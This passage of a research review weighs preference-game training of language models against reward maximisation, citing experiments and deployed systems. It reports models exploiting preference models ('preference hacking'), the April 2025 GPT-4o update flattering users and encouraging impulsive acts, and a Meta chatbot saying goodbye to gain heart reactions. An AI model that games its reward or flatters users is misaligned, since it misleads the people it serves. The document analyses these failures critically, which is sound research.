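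*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* found a similar benefit in a different game. A follower tried to write responses that would make several preference models disagree about whether its response was better than the leader's. One follower trained against a fixed leader, and another against a leader that was learning to resist it. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the follower with the learning leader satisfied every instruction in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for the follower with the fixed leader. Neither follower was trying to win comparisons, so an opponent that also learns can improve training for reasons unrelated to cyclic preferences.

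### Stackelberg learning with a small model

Pásztor and colleagues compared their leader and follower with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a common reward-maximising method that scores each sample against others for the same input. All the policies started from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They built the preference model from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

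The table gives the preference model's average score for each policy against three rivals.

| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The leader and Nash-MD were almost tied, and both beat the reward-trained policy about 61% of the time. But the games train directly for a high score from the same preference model that produced the results in the table. The earlier proofs also showed that maximising a reward can give a lower win rate even when preferences contain no cycle, so some advantage on this measure is expected. The results do not show that people would prefer the outputs of the game-trained policies, because no independent judge compared them.

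The tuning also favoured the preference-game methods, because Pásztor and colleagues tried 9 combinations of settings for RLOO, 27 for Stackelberg learning and 45 for Nash-MD. They then kept the version of each that scored best against the starting model. The best learning rate was the highest they tried and the best KL penalty was the lowest, so a wider search might have changed the results. The best reference weight for Nash-MD was 0.75, a value that did badly in the summarisation experiment.

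The follower generates twice to produce an answer, while the other policies generate once. Pásztor and colleagues therefore gave the other policies a second attempt, with the same request to improve the first answer. When the reward-trained policy revised its own answers, the preference model favoured the revision 40% of the time. The figure was 49% for Nash-MD and 61% for the Stackelberg follower. The follower also improved answers from other models, and its revisions of the reward-trained policy's answers won 67% of the time.

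Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the follower's results. But the follower was the only policy trained to revise answers, and training with a reward can also teach that skill. Kumar and colleagues, for example, used a reward model to train a language model to correct itself. The follower's results are good evidence for training on revisions, but not for replacing the reward with a game.

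The follower needs to beat a simple alternative, in which a developer uses the second generation to sample another independent answer and keeps the better of the two. A judge with a strict ranking would prefer the better of two samples to a third 67% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the follower's 61%, which is an average of predicted probabilities. Choosing between the samples also requires a judge each time someone uses the model.

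### A test with a separate judge

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* compared a policy trained with Nash-MD to one trained with Stackelberg learning. Both trained against the same preference model, a version of the General Preference Model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither policy had trained against, then judged them on 500 new prompts. It had also labelled the data for the paper's preference models.

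The judge preferred the Stackelberg leader to the Nash-MD policy 54.9% of the time. With 500 prompts, the sampling error could be as large as 4.4 points, so this preference is barely distinguishable from chance.

A third policy makes the result harder to interpret. It was rewarded during training for writing answers that five preference models would agree on, and never for winning comparisons. It still beat the Nash-MD policy 54.9% of the time and the Stackelberg leader 50.7% of the time. Its responses could be up to 1,500 tokens long in training, compared with 512 for the other two, so length may have helped it. If a policy can do this well without any preference objective, differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one kind of equilibrium is better than another. The comparison also did not include a reward-trained policy.

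### Stackelberg learning with a larger model

In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and used a 70-billion-parameter model to compare its outputs during training. They compared the results with a published DPO version of the same starting model, trained on the same prompts.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

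| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

Pásztor and colleagues emphasise that Stackelberg learning achieves much higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO, which is true of the follower when the score controls for length. The leader, which like DPO gives a single answer, is only 1.7 points ahead of DPO on the length-controlled score and 14.6 points behind on the raw score. Controlling for length lowers the DPO model's score and raises the leader's, which suggests that DPO's answers are longer. Whether this correction is fair depends on whether the extra length is padding or useful detail.

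On IFEval, the DPO model did better than both. The follower's low score seems to be partly due to the task format, because the starting model's score also fell, from 67.5% to 59.9%, when it had to revise an earlier answer. Training recovered about 2 of the 7.6 points lost.

None of these differences can be credited to the objective alone, because the DPO model learned from a fixed set of answers and judgements from leading commercial models, while the Stackelberg policies learned from their own answers, judged by a different model. A closer comparison would fit a reward to the 70-billion-parameter model's judgements and maximise it using fresh samples from the policy.

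### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

Fresh samples can improve training whether or not the method uses a reward. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a model that fills the two blanks in "The … orbits around the …". The recorded data contain one comparison, in which "the moon orbits around the earth" beats "the moon orbits around the sun".

Suppose both policies usually fill the first blank with "moon" but occasionally write "earth" by mistake. Policy 1 always fills the second blank with "earth", so its mistakes produce "the earth orbits around the earth". Policy 2 writes "earth" after "moon" but "sun" after "earth", so its mistakes still produce a true sentence. Policy 2 is better, but both policies give the same probabilities to the two recorded sentences. DPO's loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both policies.

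A judge who saw fresh samples would soon notice the false sentence. A reward model could also penalise it, if the model generalised from the recorded comparison. Swamy and colleagues add that DPO would probably avoid the problem if the trainer regularly collected comparisons of the current policy's outputs. A game may therefore beat ordinary DPO because it uses fresh data, so a fair test would give DPO fresh data too.

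The robot experiments support this explanation. When Swamy and colleagues stopped updating the reward model partway through training, the reward-based policy consistently did worse. Their main comparison avoided this problem by updating the reward model throughout, which is one reason it is more convincing than the comparisons with published DPO models.

### Policies that exploit preference models

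Replacing a reward model with a preference model does not prevent over-optimisation. Suppose people prefer an accurate summary to a padded one 60% of the time, but the preference model has seen few padded summaries and predicts only 30%. The equilibrium policy for that preference model always produces the padded summary, as would a policy that maximised a reward with the same error.

Munos and colleagues suspect that this kind of exploitation, which they call preference hacking, affected the policy that always played against the starting model. Although that policy was trained specifically to beat the starting model, PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the starting model's only 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the self-play policy and 99% for the reward-trained policy.

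Exploitation should produce a high score from the preference model used in training and a low score from a separate judge. The evidence is inconclusive because the policy's score from the training model was also low, at 93%. But that figure includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the score without the penalty may have been higher.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* looked directly for exploitable errors. Each of its five preference models learned from about 10,000 comparisons labelled by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On new comparisons, their average prediction disagreed with the labels 24.3% of the time. Errors were more common where the models disagreed with one another. The average prediction was wrong 8% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, and 41% in the tenth with the most.

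The researchers then trained a leader to avoid such disagreement and a follower to cause it. The next table compares the trained pair with the same models before training. Disagreement in a comparison counts as high if it exceeds a threshold that 10% of the original pair's comparisons reach.

| Share of generated comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
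| High disagreement and wrong prediction | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| High disagreement, wrong prediction and a clear preference from the judge | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Wrong prediction, whatever the disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The first three rows show that training can find clear errors in a preference model's predictions, and that new human judgements of those comparisons could help correct them. The last row shows that the trained pair caused fewer errors overall. The policies were trained on disagreement, not on winning comparisons, so the study does not show that Nash-MD or SPO would find the same errors in ordinary training.

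The paper also argues that preference models can be easier to exploit than reward models, because they can need more judgements to reach the same accuracy.

In 2025, Dhawal Gupta and colleagues proposed pessimistic training to reduce preference hacking. A trainer could measure preference hacking directly by repeating the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, replacing the proxy reward with a preference model and reward maximisation with equilibrium training.

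### How much of the gain could come from cycles

None of these text experiments changes only the objective while holding constant the training data, fresh samples, tuning, computation and an independent judge. Games had their clearest advantage on the small control problem, where the researchers constructed a preference cycle and the judge answered as many questions as the policy needed. On summarisation, the best Nash-MD policy was preferred to the reward-trained policy about 60% of the time, but most of the other game-based policies had no advantage. On chat, the largest gains came from a second answer that revised the first.

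Cyclic preferences would have to be common to explain a gain of 10 points. If 3% of inputs had no Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy won every comparison on those inputs and half of the comparisons on the rest, its overall win rate would be 51.5%. Xu and colleagues found low rates of strict cycles for GPT-4-Turbo, so a larger effect is unlikely for similar judges, although a population with lasting disagreements could have more cycles.

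A better signal from the preference model, a moving opponent and more careful tuning are therefore more plausible explanations for the gains on text than cycles in the preferences. Researchers could test this by taking several outputs for each input and estimating the preference between every pair. If cycles are responsible, the game's advantage should be concentrated on inputs where no output beats all the others.

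## Evidence from systems in use

Companies that run translation services and chatbots can collect far more feedback from users than researchers can afford to buy. Users also need the output for something, which paid judges usually don't. But users aren't trained to rate it, and their ratings may reflect things other than its quality.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used feedback from eBay shoppers to train a model that translates English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a translated title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

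Three bilingual experts scored 1,000 of the same translations. Their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), but the experts' scores are a weak standard because their agreement with one another was barely above chance (0.12). Three other experts then checked 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42% of them, mostly the high ones. The translated title of one packet of beans averaged one star from shoppers and 4.66 from experts. Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell whether a low rating concerned the translation, the photo, the product or the whole purchase.

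The starting model's training data contained no product titles. In the table, "imitating" means training on the logged translations of eBay's existing system as if they were reference translations. The last column gives the average share of the words in a shopper's search that appear in the translated title.

| Further training | BLEU | Search words matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46.0% |
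| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 | – |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 | – |
| Imitating five-star translations | 34.35 | – |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | – |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| Imitating all translations from searches | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Imitating those, with a reward for matching the search | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Real ratings were no more useful than shuffled ones. A network that learned to predict ratings for new translations didn't help either. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with real ratings, compared with 0.88 when the researchers replaced the ratings with automatic scores. Training against it raised the predicted rating but not BLEU, because the network overrated translations with major faults.

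Imitating five-star translations produced a large gain, but imitating a random selection of translations worked about as well. The model mainly benefited from examples of translated product titles, and the star ratings added little.

Searches were a better source of feedback. When a shopper searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles back into Spanish. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura" for lock. The title contains one of the two search words, so its reward is 0.5. Training on this reward teaches the model to prefer "candado", the word the shopper used.

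The researchers had 164,065 such clicks after filtering. Compared with imitation alone, the search reward raised the share of matched words by 5 points but BLEU by only 0.13. Some improvement in matching was to be expected, because the training rewarded it directly. The output also needed fewer edits to turn it into a reference, down from 47.9 to 46.9 per 100 words, so the model did not simply stuff titles with search terms.

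A search query contains words that the shopper would use, so it is closer to a fragment of a reference translation than to a rating. The result is therefore good evidence for choosing informative feedback, but weak evidence that implicit signals are better in general, because a click alone would not have shown which word to change.

### Learning from logs

In most of the translation experiments, the model updated as soon as it received a score. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, 2017) describes this as unrealistic for a commercial service because it adds delay and companies want to test an update before users see it. Kreutzer and colleagues add in their 2020 overview that some users give hostile or misleading feedback, citing the chatbot Tay as a warning. Companies therefore store the feedback and train on it later, when the model may differ from the one that produced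 the rated outputs.

If the old system chose its outputs at random with known probabilities, a trainer could correct for the difference between the old system and the new model by multiplying each score by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the old system's probability of producing output y for input x and π is the new model's. If the old system wrote "The train is late" for a given input 20% of the time and the new model does so 60% of the time, the trainer would multiply that output's score by three.

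A commercial translation system normally shows only its most probable output, so μ, the probability of showing an output, is 1 for that output and 0 for every other. If the system didn't show "The train is delayed", the log has no score for that translation, however good it is, and reweighting can't supply one. Showing users random alternatives would provide the missing scores, but users would also see worse translations.

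The model can still learn because words recur across sentences. If readers repeatedly give low scores to translations that contain "has delay", the model can learn to avoid the phrase elsewhere. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) reports gains of up to 2 BLEU points from logs of this kind, though the feedback was simulated.

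Training on logs can also reinforce bad outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a two-star translation has a reward of 0.25. The simplest objective multiplies each reward by the new model's probability for the logged output and sums the results, so making the two-star translation more likely still increases the total. Subtracting an average reward of, say, 0.7 turns 0.25 into −0.45, and training then makes the translation less likely.

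These corrections cannot recover information that a rating never contained. The eBay ratings also provide no evidence about cycles in shoppers' preferences, because shoppers saw only one translation of each title. The ratings failed as a training signal whether or not a single reward could represent what shoppers want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

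OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

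Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

The flattering reply ranks first once the weight exceeds 0.67. Neither signal has changed, and a thumbs down may still help find bad answers. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

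OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

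The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on similar information. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on those ratings. In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

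The problem here was a badly chosen reward, not preferences that no reward could represent. In the example, any thumbs weight below 0.67 gives a reward that ranks the honest reply first. A preference model would not have solved the problem. If most users choose the flattering reply in a direct comparison, that reply is the Condorcet winner, and equilibrium training on those comparisons would produce it every time.

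OpenAI also wrote that a single default could not capture every preference of 500 million weekly users, and it promised a choice of personalities. That would help with disagreement between users, but not with a user who enjoys a flattering answer today and regrets following it next month, because both judgements come from the same person and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records only the first.

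### Isolating the effect of user feedback

OpenAI's account is plausible, but the episode alone can't confirm it. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI had seen cases where memory made flattery worse. To measure what the thumbs signal contributed, the company would have to train the same model with and without it.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a network to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. They combined this network's score with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, whose training differed only in the weight on hearts.

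| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

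Only the weight differed, so this is much better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that a reward based on user reactions can distort a model's behaviour. The 9.7% figure is less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues calculated its margin of error as if messages were independent. They randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts. Even the 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

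Another team at Meta found similar biases in its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favours long answers over useful questions. They did not use the ratings as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but only to help select examples for imitation.

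A policy could also exploit the team's main reward, which came from paid annotators' comparisons. For the twelfth version of the chatbot, a reward model trained on user conversations preferred the new replies to the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the win rate from the first model below 65%. This limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based largely on one failure, and engagement is a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot is good for its users.

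### What developers say they train on

Nie and colleagues also trained a pairwise model, which reads two replies together, alongside an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, the pairwise model was right 72% to 73% of the time and the reward model 71%. But they used only the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. They used the pairwise model as a second check when evaluating new versions, because a policy that has learned to exploit one model may not be able to exploit the other.

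In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA uses a pairwise judge during training. The judge is a language model that reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. NVIDIA says it uses such a judge because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. It does not give cyclic preferences as a reason. The policy trains with GRPO, which needs one number for each response.

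*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has a similar judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt and combines the results into rewards. *Nemotron 3 Nano* samples 16 responses for each prompt, and comparing every pair of that many would take 120 comparisons.

Preference cycles may still influence a score computed from comparisons. If the combined score mostly reflects how a response compares with the others, it resembles SPO's share of wins, which changes as the policy changes. If it mostly reflects the judge's separate helpfulness scores, it is much closer to an ordinary reward.

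Shopee, an online shopping company, uses a simpler comparison for its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), when a reference answer is available, a judge compares the model's output with it. The output gets a reward of 1 if it is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. Because every output for a prompt is compared with the same reference, the reward cannot represent a cycle of preferences among the model's own outputs. It also cannot distinguish an output that barely matches the reference from one that is far better.

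Other developers replace an overall judgement with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search for sources and write long answers. A judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and training maximises the expected rubric score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports better results from rubrics than from having a judge rate the whole answer on a fixed scale.

Rubrics keep more information about why an answer is good, but adding up the marks still gives one number. Suppose three summaries get these marks:

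| Summary | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A judge who prefers whichever summary is better on more criteria would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, as May's students did with marriage partners. The rubric rates all three equally. That may be a reasonable way to resolve the cycle, but the result depends on the choice of criteria and their weights. *RubricCraft* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a rubric as its reward will also optimise for the rubric's defects.

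Where a program can check the answer, as in much of maths and programming, a single number is uncontroversial as a measure of correctness.

All of these systems convert judgements into a number for each output before using them in reinforcement learning. DPO comes closest to being an exception. Nie and colleagues apply it directly to a small set of pairs to fix urgent problems with safety and style, but it still contains an implicit reward.

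This is a small sample, and companies choose what to disclose. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not list all the signals or explain how it calculates the primary one, so outsiders can't tell how much of that signal comes from comparisons. A company could also be using equilibrium training without having described it.

The popularity of scores is also weak evidence that they represent preferences well. Scores suit GRPO and the selection of training examples, and they take less computation than comparing every pair, so a developer might keep a reward even if a preference game produced slightly better answers. Meta could have tested this. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of its chatbot from the same checkpoint, one with GRPO and one with a form of DPO that uses fresh samples, and GRPO did 1.5% better on one measure of engagement in an A/B test. They did not report a similar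 test of their pairwise model as a training signal.
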